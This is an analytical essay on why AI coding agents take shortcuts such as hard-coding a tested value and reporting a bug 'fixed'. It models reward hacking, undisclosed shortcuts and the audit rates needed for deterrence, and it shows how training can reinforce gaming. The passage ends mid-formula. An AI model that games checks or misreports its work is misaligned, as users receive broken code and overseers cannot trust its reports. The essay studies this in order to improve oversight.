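# When capable AI agents rationally cut corners, and what overseers can infer

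## Shortcuts, rewards and the cost of thinking

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read a project's files, edit them and run programs. Suppose a program overcharges for shipping heavy parcels, and a user gives the agent a bug report and a test that fails because of the bug. The test uses a 25-kilogram parcel. The agent can look for the cause, which may mean reading a dozen files and trying several repairs, or it can add a line that returns the expected price whenever the weight is exactly 25. Either way, the test passes and the agent reports "fixed", but if the agent only added the line, the program still overcharges a customer with a 30-kilogram parcel.

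The special case needs fewer steps and less text, and it earns just as much reward when reward depends only on passing the test. *Resource rationality* means choosing the decision method that gives the best result after a deduction for the computation it uses. Psychologists and computer scientists developed the idea largely to explain how limited minds and machines can do well with rules of thumb. It applies equally to a trained AI system that gains from passing a test and must use text or time to think, and the best rule of thumb for that system may be one its designers never wanted.

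Not every false report that a problem is fixed comes from a shortcut. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend a program over several stages, the agents stopped when their own tests passed, but those tests were poor evidence that the code worked. Across groups of comparable runs, the average pass rate on the benchmark's hidden tests was 52.9% when the agent's last self-test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed. In stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of cases. An agent can't be hiding an error it hasn't noticed, although stopping early may itself have been a way to save effort.

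### How a checker's verdict trains a model

A language model produces text in *tokens*, each a short word or a piece of one. Every token takes computation, so the usual measure of a model's effort is the number of tokens it produces. Many current models write at length before they answer, trying and discarding approaches. This text is the model's *written reasoning*, also called its "chain of thought".

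Developers first train a language model to predict text, then often train it further by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug, which gains reward for moving the mug nearer the sink and loses reward for breaking it. For a language model, the task might be solving a mathematics problem or fixing a bug. The model makes many attempts, and a *checker* scores each one. The checker may be a set of tests, a program that compares answers, or another model. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, regardless of how they earned their scores, unless the designers made the reward measure that too.

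The *intended objective* is what the designer or user wants done, whether or not anyone measures it. The *proxy reward* is the score that stands in for it, and the two can diverge. Dharna and colleagues' cleaning robot is supposed to put everything where it belongs, but if it is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, it can push things under the table instead. Hiding the clutter is a *loophole*, a way to pass the check without meeting the intended objective. *Reward hacking* is earning proxy reward through a loophole while failing that objective. According to Dharna and colleagues, experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions.

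*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains why loopholes are so common by describing scoring as a kind of lossy compression. The checker reduces the many features people care about in an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to one number. Very different behaviours can then get the same score, as when a valid proof and an invented argument are rated equally. The survey also hypothesises that training pushes models towards these blind spots because getting a high score there takes less computation. A resource-rational model can make this hypothesis precise.

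Strong checkers are harder to fool than weak ones, but they take more effort to build. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark, has a clear example of a weak checker, a test written by the agent itself. The benchmark's designers had taken a function that processes incoming email and replaced its whole body with a line that returns zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a situation in which the working function has nothing to do. The test checked that the result was zero, that no calls had gone out and that the mailbox still held two messages, but the broken version meets all three conditions too. The reference tests used situations in which the working function has visible effects, such as a rule that deletes messages and shrinks the mailbox from three to one. Writing that sort of test requires thinking about how a broken program would behave, which is much of the extra effort in building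 a strong checker.

Exploits do not always save effort. Dharna and colleagues also recount a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the seekers learned to bring a box to a ramp, jump on top and surf it to the hiders' shelter, using a quirk of the physics engine. This manoeuvre doesn't seem to save effort, and the effort of thinking explains little of it. The cases that matter here are those where using the loophole also takes less effort.

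### Legitimate and illegitimate shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a method that earns the reward with less work than the task calls for. Many shortcuts are good practice. A programmer who recognises a bug from last month reuses the same fix, and a program looks up a result it has already computed instead of computing it again. A shortcut is *illegitimate* when the designer or user would reject it if they knew about it. The user with the shipping bug would reject the line about 25-kilogram parcels but would welcome the reused fix.

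The technique alone does not determine which kind a shortcut is. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied models that reach correct answers to hard science problems without the reasoning the problems are meant to test. They ask whether the shortcut replaced an essential step, whether it bypassed the targeted skill, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer. In one pair of chemistry solutions, both tested candidates, but Ren and colleagues accept only the first. Asked to identify a metal salt, a model derived an equation from the given masses, tried iron, checked every stated condition and used the equation to exclude the alternatives. Asked to identify a thallium salt, a model recalled thallium sulfate and checked it against the one figure meant to decide the answer, a metal content of 81%. It never computed the figures for thallium carbonate (87%)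 or thallium nitrate (77%).

Their verdict on another problem is more debatable. The model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, roughly 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and found the primes. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because a numerical search replaced the number theory that the problem was meant to elicit. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so once the product matches, the answer is certain. Someone who only needed the factors would call this an excellent method, though an examiner might not. Whether the method is legitimate depends on what the person who set the task wanted, and an overseer who sees only the agent's work may be unable to judge that. Even the doctoral-level experts who labelled solutions for the study marked some as boundary calls.

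Whether a shortcut is disclosed is separate from whether it is legitimate. The coding agent could add its special case and write, "I could not find the cause, so this only handles the tested weight." The shortcut would still be illegitimate, but the user would know to reject the patch. Similarly, Ren and colleagues' grading treats openly skipping required work as skipping, but accepts a declared estimate. An *undisclosed shortcut* is an illegitimate shortcut that the agent mentions in neither its report nor its written reasoning.

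An agent can report a shortcut without admitting that it did anything wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what agents wrote in 681 runs that two automated judges had both labelled as reward hacking. A third model classified 291 of these runs (42.7%) as cases where the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. A careful reader could find these shortcuts in the text, but a user who skims for the word "success" is hardly better off than if the agent had not mentioned them.

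### Economy that people want: resource-rational contractualism

It would be a mistake to respond to all this by demanding maximum effort everywhere. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should economise even on moral reasoning. Contractualism is the view that the right thing to do is what the affected parties would agree to under fair conditions. Working out such an agreement from scratch for every decision is slow and expensive, so the proposal gives an AI system a range of methods. At the cheap end are stored rules, such as not interfering with other people's property without permission. At the costly end the system simulates a negotiation between everyone affected. It should choose the method *m* that solves

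$$\max_{m \in M} \; E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

Here *x<sub>m</sub>* is the arrangement the method reaches, Δ*u<sub>i</sub>* is what person *i* gains from it compared with no cooperation, and *C* is the cost of using the method. Because the gains are multiplied together, the whole benefit is zero if any one person gains nothing.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 invented cases an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open the protected file of a research collaborator who can't be reached. In the easy half, the usual rule and a simulated negotiation give the same answer. In the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protects. Models that followed rules used few tokens and did poorly on the hard cases. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect on both halves but used the most tokens. Another prompt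 told models to pick a method after considering how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. With this prompt, models mostly used rules for the easy cases and simulated a negotiation more often for the hard ones. They were generally accurate, and used more tokens than models that only followed rules but fewer than models that always negotiated.

This small demonstration shows that models can ration their thinking when asked, but not how well they would do so on real decisions. The researchers wrote both the cases and the correct answers, and "correct" meant what contractualism recommends. The method also requires the agent to estimate the stakes before doing the thinking that might reveal them, so it will apply the stored rule to a case that looks ordinary at first glance, even if the stakes are high.

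Still, most users would accept the saving of effort that the proposal describes if they knew of it. It is acceptable because the term on the left of the formula is the benefit to the people concerned. If we replaced that term with a checker's verdict and changed nothing else, the same calculation would favor the line about 25-kilogram parcels.

### From bounded rationality to resource rationality

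This arithmetic goes back to 1955, when the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected to the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows every option and computes the best. Simon wanted a model of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity real organisms have. One of his simplifications was to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A person selling a house might settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon had to answer the objection that $25,000 is better than $16,000. That objection doesn't apply to a pass/fail checker, because the reward has only two values and any passing attempt earns the higher one.

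Simon's work gave no general account of how long to go on thinking. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald supplied one in 1991 by treating each step of thought as an action with benefits and drawbacks. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the outcome from one more step of thinking, minus the loss from the time and resources it uses. A rational agent stops thinking when no available step has positive value. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, illustrates this *metareasoning*, or reasoning about reasoning, with a chess player who does not work out how to win after a stupid reply that the opponent is unlikely to make.

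But deciding what to think about also takes thought. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian avoided this regress by having the designer look for the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment, rather than the best action or the best train of thought before each action. Such a program is *bounded-optimal*, even if it sometimes chooses badly. This approach suits trained models, because training also adjusts a whole policy over many tasks rather than selecting actions one at a time.

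Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned these ideas into a method for studying people. The researcher specifies the problem, the available mental operations and their costs, works out which rule of thumb does best after costs, and compares it with behaviour. In their account, evolution and learning have mostly solved this optimisation before a person faces a decision. Similarly, a coding agent's special case can be resource-rational even if the agent never weighed the options, because training may already have favoured it. Lieder and Griffiths allow the researcher to revise the assumed costs when predictions fail, which is a weakness because someone free to choose the costs afterwards can make almost any behaviour look rational. A serious test on AI systems therefore has to fix or measure the costs before comparing predictions with behaviour.

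With language models, researchers can sometimes set the penalty for computation themselves. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained two small Llama models with a reward that rose as the written reasoning made the right answer more probable and fell by a fixed amount per token. The models used 23–32% fewer tokens than models trained on correctness alone and were at least as accurate. More often nobody sets the penalty openly, and an observer has to infer the *price of compute*, written λ, which is how much reward the agent behaves as if it loses per unit of computation.

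Benthall and Lujan (2026) note in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* that AI safety research already uses resource rationality, but mainly because AI systems must serve people whose own minds are limited. Here the limited reasoner is the AI system, and people oversee it. They can set a *compute budget*, which limits the tokens, time or tool calls an agent may use on a task. They can also *audit* the agent, applying a strong check to some of its outputs because they lack the resources to check them all. For the other outputs, they must rely on the agent's answer, the amount of effort it used and whatever it wrote while working. The questions are when, if ever, cutting corners is the rational choice for such an agent, and whether an observer can tell.

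## A model of when a shortcut pays

Partway through fixing the shipping bug, the coding agent has read several files and has a patch that might pass the test. It can hand in the patch or keep thinking. If it keeps thinking, it can work on the cause of the overcharge or on the line that returns the expected price for 25-kilogram parcels. Both choices depend on how the expected reward compares with the computation required, and simple arithmetic shows when that comparison favours the shortcut.

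### When to stop thinking

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, writes the value of one more step of thinking as

$$\mathrm{mVOC}(s_t) = E\left[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \mid s_t\right] - \kappa$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the agent's state after *t* steps, including the files it has read and the repairs it has tried. *V*(*s<sub>t</sub>*) is the agent's expected gain if it stops now and submits its best answer so far. *E* averages over the possible outcomes of the next step, and κ is what the agent gives up by taking that step. The agent should keep thinking while the result is positive.

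Suppose an agent gains 1 for passing the test and loses 0.005 for every thousand tokens of thinking. The current patch has a 60% chance of passing, and another thousand tokens would raise that to 62% on average. The expected net gain is 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015, so the agent should continue. If the next thousand tokens would add only 0.3 of a percentage point, the expected gain of 0.003 would be less than the 0.005 lost, and the agent should stop even though the patch may well fail.

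The rule does not depend on how hard the task is. Wang points out that a hard problem can still offer a promising next step, which makes it worth continuing. An agent that follows the rule gives up on a hard task only when no available step is promising enough.

*V* depends on the agent's objective. Suppose the agent notices that special-casing the tested weight would give it a 95% chance of passing the test. If its objective is to pass the test and nobody audits the result, *V* rises to 0.95. Further thought could then add at most 0.05, which justifies at most 10 thousand more tokens. An agent with the same stopping rule and the same penalty per token, but whose objective was to charge customers correctly, would value the special case at close to zero and keep looking for the cause.

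The figure of 10 thousand tokens is an instance of a general limit. The *value of perfect information* is how much the agent would gain by learning everything relevant at no cost. *Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most this value divided by the cost of one computation.

Wang's formula counts only the gain from the next step, but some steps help only in combination. Reading the file that stores the shipping rates may not improve the patch until the agent has also read the file that uses them. An agent that looks one step ahead sees no gain in reading either file, so it stops. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses Russell and Wefald's fuller definition, which counts the improvement from taking a step and then continuing in the best way, minus the effort the whole sequence takes. *Selecting Computations* shows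 that the best policy continues wherever the one-step rule does, so a short-sighted agent can stop too early but never too late. This probably favours shortcuts, since debugging often takes several steps that help only in combination, while adding a special case helps immediately.

### Choosing between honest work and a shortcut

Lieder and Griffiths rank whole methods by the same kind of subtraction. For an agent that can either do the task as intended or use a loophole, the two values are

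$$U_{\text{honest}} = p_h R - \lambda c_h$$

$$U_{\text{shortcut}} = (1-q)\,p_s R - \lambda c_s - qF$$

The agent receives a reward *R* if the checker accepts its work. The checker accepts honest work with probability *p<sub>h</sub>* and the shortcut with probability *p<sub>s</sub>*. Honest work uses *c<sub>h</sub>* units of computation, and the shortcut uses *c<sub>s</sub>*. Each unit lowers the agent's payoff by λ, which may be a side effect of training. An audit catches the shortcut with probability *q*, in which case the agent loses any reward and incurs a penalty *F*. For simplicity, audits never flag honest work, and they can catch a shortcut whether or not it fooled the checker.

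A shortcut "pays" here only when the training signal makes the agent more likely to take it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test for whether an agent is "incentivized" towards a behaviour.

For illustration only, suppose the task is hard and *R* = 1, λ = 0.005 per thousand tokens, *q* = 0.3 and *F* = 0.2.

| | Honest work | Shortcut |
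|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 40 thousand | 4 thousand |
| Chance that the checker accepts | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Expected reward, allowing for audits | 0.70 | 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 |
| Cost of compute | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected penalty | 0 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| Net value | 0.50 | 0.585 |

If the agent has to commit to one method at the start, it takes the shortcut. If tokens were free, honest work would be worth more, at 0.70 against 0.605. But honest work uses 36 thousand more tokens, so its lead of 0.095 disappears at a price of about 0.0026 per thousand. Below that price the agent works honestly, and above it the agent takes the shortcut, even with the same model, checker and audits.

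On an easy task, honest work might take 10 thousand tokens and succeed 95% of the time. If the shortcut is unchanged, honest work nets 0.90, well above what the shortcut nets. More auditing can also make honest work the better choice on the hard task. At the original price of compute, the agent goes back to honest work once *q* exceeds about 0.37.

Rearranging the two formulas separates the temptation from the risk. The shortcut pays when

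$$q\,(p_s R + F) \;<\; (p_s - p_h)R + \lambda(c_h - c_s)$$

The left side is what the agent expects to lose to audits, 0.345 in the example. The right side is what it gains, 0.43, of which 0.25 comes from a higher chance of passing the checker and 0.18 from saved computation. If saving computation were worth nothing to the agent (λ = 0), only the 0.18 would disappear, and the shortcut would still win if audits caught fewer than about 22% of shortcuts. Abundant computation therefore cannot by itself keep an agent honest when a shortcut is more likely than honest work to pass the checker.

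The economist Gary Becker applied the same reasoning to crime in 1968, treating an offence as a bet in which the offender weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. Agarwal and colleagues carry Becker's calculation over to AI systems and define a *deterrence margin*,

$$I = p_{\text{audit}}(r_A - r_M) - \Omega$$

where *r<sub>A</sub>* is the reward for work that passes an audit or escapes one, *r<sub>M</sub>* is the (usually negative) reward for getting caught, and Ω is the extra gain from misbehaving. The agent behaves well when the margin is positive. This is the same inequality with audits that always reach the right verdict. Agarwal and colleagues simply assume that some Ω exists, for instance because training has rewarded persuasive wrong answers. Resource rationality gives it two components that a researcher can try to measure, the better odds and the saved computation.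 The shortcut model is cruder in another respect, because it treats *q* as fixed. Agarwal and colleagues give the auditor costs of its own, so the auditor has less reason to check once misbehaviour becomes rare.

### Giving up, or trying first and cheating later

An agent can also decline the task. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models applicants who must meet a firm's threshold and can improve honestly, fake their features or not try. An applicant fakes exactly when faking leaves them better off than either alternative. In the shortcut model, declining uses no tokens and earns nothing, so its value is zero.

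This changes what audits achieve on very hard tasks. If honest work on a task takes 120 thousand tokens and succeeds only 30% of the time, it nets −0.30, so no level of auditing will make the agent choose it. The agent takes the shortcut until *q* reaches about 0.81, and beyond that it gives up. For an overseer, a refusal is usually better than a fake repair, but too many refusals make an agent useless. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the problem-solving model alone in their coding experiments, it came to abstain almost everywhere.

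A coding agent may not have to commit at the start, either. It can run the test on its repair before submitting and turn to the special case only if the repair fails. In the worked example this plan is worth

$$0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.585 - 0.20 \approx 0.68$$

which beats both honest work alone (0.50) and the immediate shortcut (0.585). The agent would skip the honest attempt only if the price of compute rose above about 0.0074 per thousand tokens.

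The fallback plan makes deterrence harder. After a failed repair, the agent has already spent the 40 thousand tokens, and if it has no better repair to try, it is choosing between the shortcut and nothing. An audit risk of 40% would deter an agent that had to commit at the start, but deterring one that has just failed takes a risk of about 81%, as on the very hard task. The fallback plan also leaves a different record of token use. An agent that commits to the shortcut uses 4 thousand tokens, while one that falls back on it uses 44 thousand, more than a successful repair would have used.

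### What the model predicts

If everything else stays the same, the model predicts that an agent will take shortcuts

- more often as tasks get harder, so that honest work needs more tokens or succeeds less often;
- more often as loopholes get cheaper to find;
- more often as compute gets dearer, provided the shortcut uses fewer tokens than honest work;
- less often as detection gets likelier.

In the model, an agent facing a single task switches abruptly between honest work and the shortcut. The switch comes at different points for different tasks, so the share of shortcuts should change gradually across a varied set. Harder tasks should also lead to more shortcuts under the fallback plan, in which the agent tries honestly first, because more of its honest attempts fail.

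The prediction that harder tasks bring more shortcuts holds only if everything else stays equal. A harder task may come with a stricter checker or a loophole that is harder to find, and then shortcuts could become rarer. But the shape of the success curve gives another reason to expect less honest effort on very hard tasks. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models long-lived personal AI assistants for which effort *e* costs ½*c<sub>e</sub>e*², so each additional unit costs more than the last. The chance of success *p* follows an S-shaped logistic curve that rises with effort and falls with the complexity of the task. A little more effort raises *p* at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0.0475 when *p* is 5%. Extra work on a nearly hopeless task therefore achieves very little, while a special case may be as easy to write as ever.

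A loophole takes effort to find as well as to use. In the worked example, an agent that commits at the start would stay honest if finding and using the loophole took more than 21 thousand tokens. An agent that has met the same kind of test before hardly needs to search, so a loophole that once took too much effort can become the best option even though the task hasn't changed.

The risk of getting caught can grow with each additional check. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* models an applicant who risks discovery on each faked feature, so the chance of getting caught is one minus the product of the chances of escaping each check. If a shortcut has to get past two independent audits that each catch 30% of shortcuts, the combined risk is 51%. In the worked example, that risk is high enough to make honest work the better choice again for an agent that commits at the start.

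Wrongful accusations, by contrast, make the shortcut harder to deter. If audits also wrongly flagged 10% of honest attempts, with the same loss of reward and the same penalty, the value of honest work on the hard task would fall from 0.50 to 0.41. The audit risk needed to deter the shortcut would then rise from about 0.37 to 0.45. An overseer who makes audits stricter therefore has to catch enough additional shortcuts to offset the effect of punishing more honest work.

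### Why capability has no fixed effect

More capable agents are better both at doing the work and at finding loopholes. Each method needs less compute and becomes more reliable, so whether these agents cheat more or less depends on which method improves faster. Here are three invented agents on the same hard task, with the same price of compute, audit risk and penalty as before.

| Agent | Honest work | Net value | Shortcut | Net value | Choice |
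|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable | 60 thousand tokens, 50% accepted | 0.20 | 50 thousand tokens, 60% accepted | 0.11 | Honest work |
| Middling | 40 thousand tokens, 70% accepted | 0.50 | 4 thousand tokens, 95% accepted | 0.585 | Shortcut |
| More capable | 15 thousand tokens, 90% accepted | 0.825 | 1 thousand tokens, 99% accepted | 0.63 | Honest work |

The least capable agent is honest because it struggles to find the loophole, and the most capable agent is honest because it has little need for it. But the most capable agent may also be better at hiding a shortcut. If its skill cut the audit risk from 0.3 to 0.1, the shortcut would be worth about 0.87 and the agent would cheat.

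On a fixed task, a sufficiently capable agent does better by working honestly if there is any real chance of detection. Honest work that takes no effort and always succeeds earns the full reward *R*, while the shortcut earns at most (1 − *q*)*R* − *qF*. In practice, though, people give more capable agents harder tasks, where honest work is again slow and uncertain. If an evaluation finds no cheating on last year's tasks, the reason may only be that those tasks have become easy. A fair comparison of two models would report how much effort honest work took for each, as well as how often each cheated.

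### The regress objection

Thinking takes effort, and so does deciding how much to think. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. That person could first decide how to deliberate about savings, but could also decide how to make that decision, and so on without end. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) makes the same point in symbols. An agent could replace the utility of a policy, *U*(π), with *U*(π) − *C*(π), where *C*(π) is a penalty for the effort of evaluating the policy. Finding the policy that maximises this new quantity is itself a decision problem with its own penalty, *C*′(π), and subtracting that creates another problem, so an agent that tried to solve the whole series would never start on the shipping bug.

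Stopping at the first level of metareasoning doesn't help much if the agent tries to do it perfectly. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none when the underlying reasoner is good, because the agent without it reaches the same answer with less computation. A moderate amount can beat both. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) keeps the amount moderate by roughly estimating the value of computation, in time that grows linearly with the number of available actions.

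Russell and Subramanian, like Lieder and Griffiths, give the standard reply that design or learning determines the agent's policy before it encounters the task. In a language model, training determines the policy by building habits.

Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a psychological model of how such a habit can form. A person sees some features of a problem, picks a strategy and then observes both the quality of the result and the time it took. Over many problems, the person learns to predict the value of strategy *s* on a problem with features *f*:

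$$\mathrm{VOC}(s, f) = E[U \mid s, f] - \gamma\, E[T \mid s, f]$$

*U* is the quality of the outcome, *T* is the time and γ is the reward forgone per unit of time, which corresponds to λ. For a coding agent, a relevant feature might be a single visible test with one expected number. If special cases had been worthwhile on many similar-looking bugs, the agent would not have to work out that one is worthwhile on this bug.

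The reply works, but it limits what we can claim for the model. A habit triggered by a few features of a task will sometimes be wrong, so the agent may fake a repair that would have taken two minutes. Lieder and Griffiths accept that even a resource-rational mind will be too impulsive in some cases and overthink others, because choosing the ideal amount of thought every time is harder than making the original decision. They claim only that the mechanism does well on average in the environment that shaped it. A single shortcut, whether pointless or well judged, is therefore weak evidence for or against the model.

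The applicants in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* know the audit risk before they act, but a trained agent may not, in which case its behaviour depends on the *q* it faced during training. Doubling audits after deployment would then probably change little until the company retrains the model or gives it a cue that it has learned to connect with audits.

Calling a shortcut resource-rational does not excuse it. Thorstad would judge the policy and the action separately, because a sensible way of deciding can still produce an irrational act. For example, someone might book the first acceptable hotel room and miss a much better one. The false repair is worse because it serves the proxy reward instead of the user.

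### Can the model explain anything at all?

Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020) complained in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article that the resource-rational approach "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint". Lieder and Griffiths answered that researchers must either base the constraints they assume on evidence or test them. They also acknowledged that the approach adds two degrees of freedom, the available computational resources and their costs, to the three that rational models already had.

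The charge applies to the shortcut model unless someone fixes its numbers. If an agent cheats on the hard task, a defender of the model can say that λ must be above 0.0026, and if it doesn't, that λ must be lower or the agent must expect more audits. With *R* set to 1, the model still has seven free quantities, and some combination of their values will fit any single choice.

*R*, *F* and *q* are the easiest of the quantities that researchers must fix in advance, because an experimenter can set the reward and penalty during training and audit a random share of outputs with a check whose catch rate is known. The experimenter can measure honest work by closing the loophole and recording how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds, then measure the shortcut by telling the same model to use the loophole and recording the same two figures. Researchers can set λ through an explicit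 charge per token, as De Sabbata and colleagues did, or estimate it from where the model stops on separate tasks that have no loophole, but they must not change it afterwards.

Suppose experimenters estimate λ at 0.004 and keep the rest of the worked example unchanged. An agent that must commit at the start should then take the shortcut on the hard task, where it scores 0.589 against 0.54 for honest work, and do honest work on the easy one. If the agent did the reverse across many similar tasks, the model would be wrong about that agent. A weaker test assumes only that λ stays constant, whatever its value. The experimenters make the loophole harder to find or audit more often, and check whether the agent takes fewer shortcuts.

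Estimating λ from stopping behaviour is difficult. Wang used existing data to compare people with six open-weight reasoning models. On a set of visual puzzles, the models tended to write longer reasoning for the puzzles that took people longer. But within a given puzzle, people spent longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, while the models wrote more when they failed. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the result for models comes from comparing different models on the same puzzle.

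Wang offers two explanations for the long failures. The models may keep expecting the next step to help, or training may have rewarded features of long answers for their own sake. If the first explanation is right, the models could be facing a real penalty for using tokens but misjudging how much more tokens will help. If the second is right, the model's objective itself rewards long text, and a researcher who took the length as a sign that the penalty on computation is small would misestimate λ.

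Wang proposes an experiment to measure part of what is missing. Researchers would assign runs of the same model on the same problem to different token budgets at random, and estimate

$$p(\text{correct} \mid \mathrm{do}(B=b),\ \text{model},\ \text{item})$$

where *do* means that the experimenter sets the budget *B* and does not merely observe how much the model chose to write. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, extra thinking is useful on average even though many long attempts fail. If accuracy levels off and the model would still write more, the extra text is bringing little further success. The same curve supplies *p<sub>h</sub>* for each value of *c<sub>h</sub>*, so researchers could measure the return on honest work before asking whether a shortcut beats it.

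## How training reinforces shortcuts

A coding agent can get into the habit of making repairs like the line about 25-kilogram parcels without ever comparing how much effort different repairs take. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so if low-effort methods score well sooner or more reliably than thorough ones, the trained model will behave as if it were saving effort.

### Where a price of compute comes from

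Developers sometimes write a penalty for token use into the training code. De Sabbata and colleagues deducted a fixed amount, λ, from the reward for each token. Suppose two patches pass the test, one after 40 thousand tokens and the other after 4 thousand. Without a penalty, both receive a reward of 1. With a penalty of 0.005 per thousand tokens, they receive 0.80 and 0.98, so training favours the patch that took fewer tokens, whether it repairs the bug neatly or only special-cases the test.

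A cap on tokens can favor shortcuts even when training doesn't penalize token use. Developers limit how much a model may write in one attempt, and an attempt that reaches the cap before submitting a patch gets no reward. On the hard task in the worked example, honest work passes 70% of the time and uses 36 thousand more tokens than the shortcut. If a cap cuts off 40% of honest attempts and the rest pass as often as before, the honest pass rate falls to 42%, while the shortcut finishes well within the cap. That loss of 0.28 favors the shortcut as much as a penalty of about 0.0078 per thousand tokens would. A time limit has the same effect on an agent that has to wait for slow tests.

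Easy methods also succeed sooner by chance. If each step of a method goes right 90% of the time, a three-step method works on 73% of tries and a thirty-step method on about 4%. Early in training, a model therefore finds mostly short methods, and its later behaviour depends on how the training algorithm uses those first successes.

### Learning from a group of answers

One common algorithm is *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. It samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each with the checker and compares each score with the group's average. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the standard formula, in which answer *i* receives the *advantage*

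$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the answer's reward, *r̄* is the group's mean reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The algorithm then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If two of eight patches pass the test and earn 1 each, the mean is 0.25. Before the division, each passing patch gets +0.75 and each failing patch gets −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the rewards for that prompt don't change the model.

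Suppose that, at the start of training, 20% of the agent's patches are special cases and 2% are real repairs, that both kinds always pass, and that everything else fails. Token use isn't penalized and nobody audits. The two methods are then equally good by the previous section's arithmetic. But the agent produces special cases ten times as often, so the algorithm reinforces them ten times as often. A group of eight contains at least one special case 83% of the time and at least one real repair only 15% of the time. As special cases spread, the group average rises and real repairs gain less. A real repair gets +0.875 if it is the only success in its group, but only +0.125 if it appears beside six passing special cases and one failure. Once every patch passes, real repairs gain nothing more. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this sort of process "rich-get-richer".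 The shortcut model has no term for it, because it compares methods only by their value and not by how common they were at the start.

Which strategies are common at the start of reinforcement learning depends largely on the text the model learned from beforehand. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use different strategies from that earlier data for different problems, and that this selection sometimes contributes more to performance than improving the strategies does. A model trained on plenty of code with hard-coded test values therefore already has that shortcut available when reinforcement learning begins.

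Soubki and colleagues found that training reinforced a shortcut even though it rewarded only correct answers. They gave a small Qwen model multiple-choice arithmetic problems, such as (36 + 22) × 6, along with a remark that another person had suggested one of the four options. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test, while models whose training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time ignored them. The dividing line is about where one would expect it for a model that is bad at arithmetic, since a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Following more reliable hints was an easier way to be right than working out the answer.

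They track such changes with the *Price equation*, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. For a trait that anyone can read off an answer, it says

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where *s* records whether an answer has the trait, *T* is the share of answers that have it, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability. If 30% of patches contain a special case and an update multiplies the probability of each by 1.2, the share rises to 36%. The trait need not cause the reward. It only has to turn up in the answers that training makes more likely. In the hint experiment the equation's estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The equation is an identity, so a close match shows that the sampling worked. As Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, it accounts for changes between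 two points in training and does not forecast them.

### When bluffing beats trying

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) makes forecasts. In one of its tasks, a model reads a short Python function and says whether it is correct. One function should return the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression, but a planted error makes it multiply the common difference by *n* − 2 instead of *n* − 1. The model can answer BUGGY and give a counterexample, which a program can check. With a first term of 1, a difference of 2 and *n* = 5, for example, the function returns 7 instead of 9. The model can also answer CORRECT, but no test can confirm that answer, because tests can only reveal bugs. The model earns a reward of *b* for CORRECT without any check, *r* for BUGGY with a working counterexample, and nothing if the counterexample fails. On a broken function, answering CORRECT is a *bluff*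 that always earns *b*, while an honest attempt earns *r* only with probability *p*.

Consider a group of *n* answers about a broken function, of which *k* are bluffs. Bottman and Oblomkov subtract the group's mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, which gives expected advantages of

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

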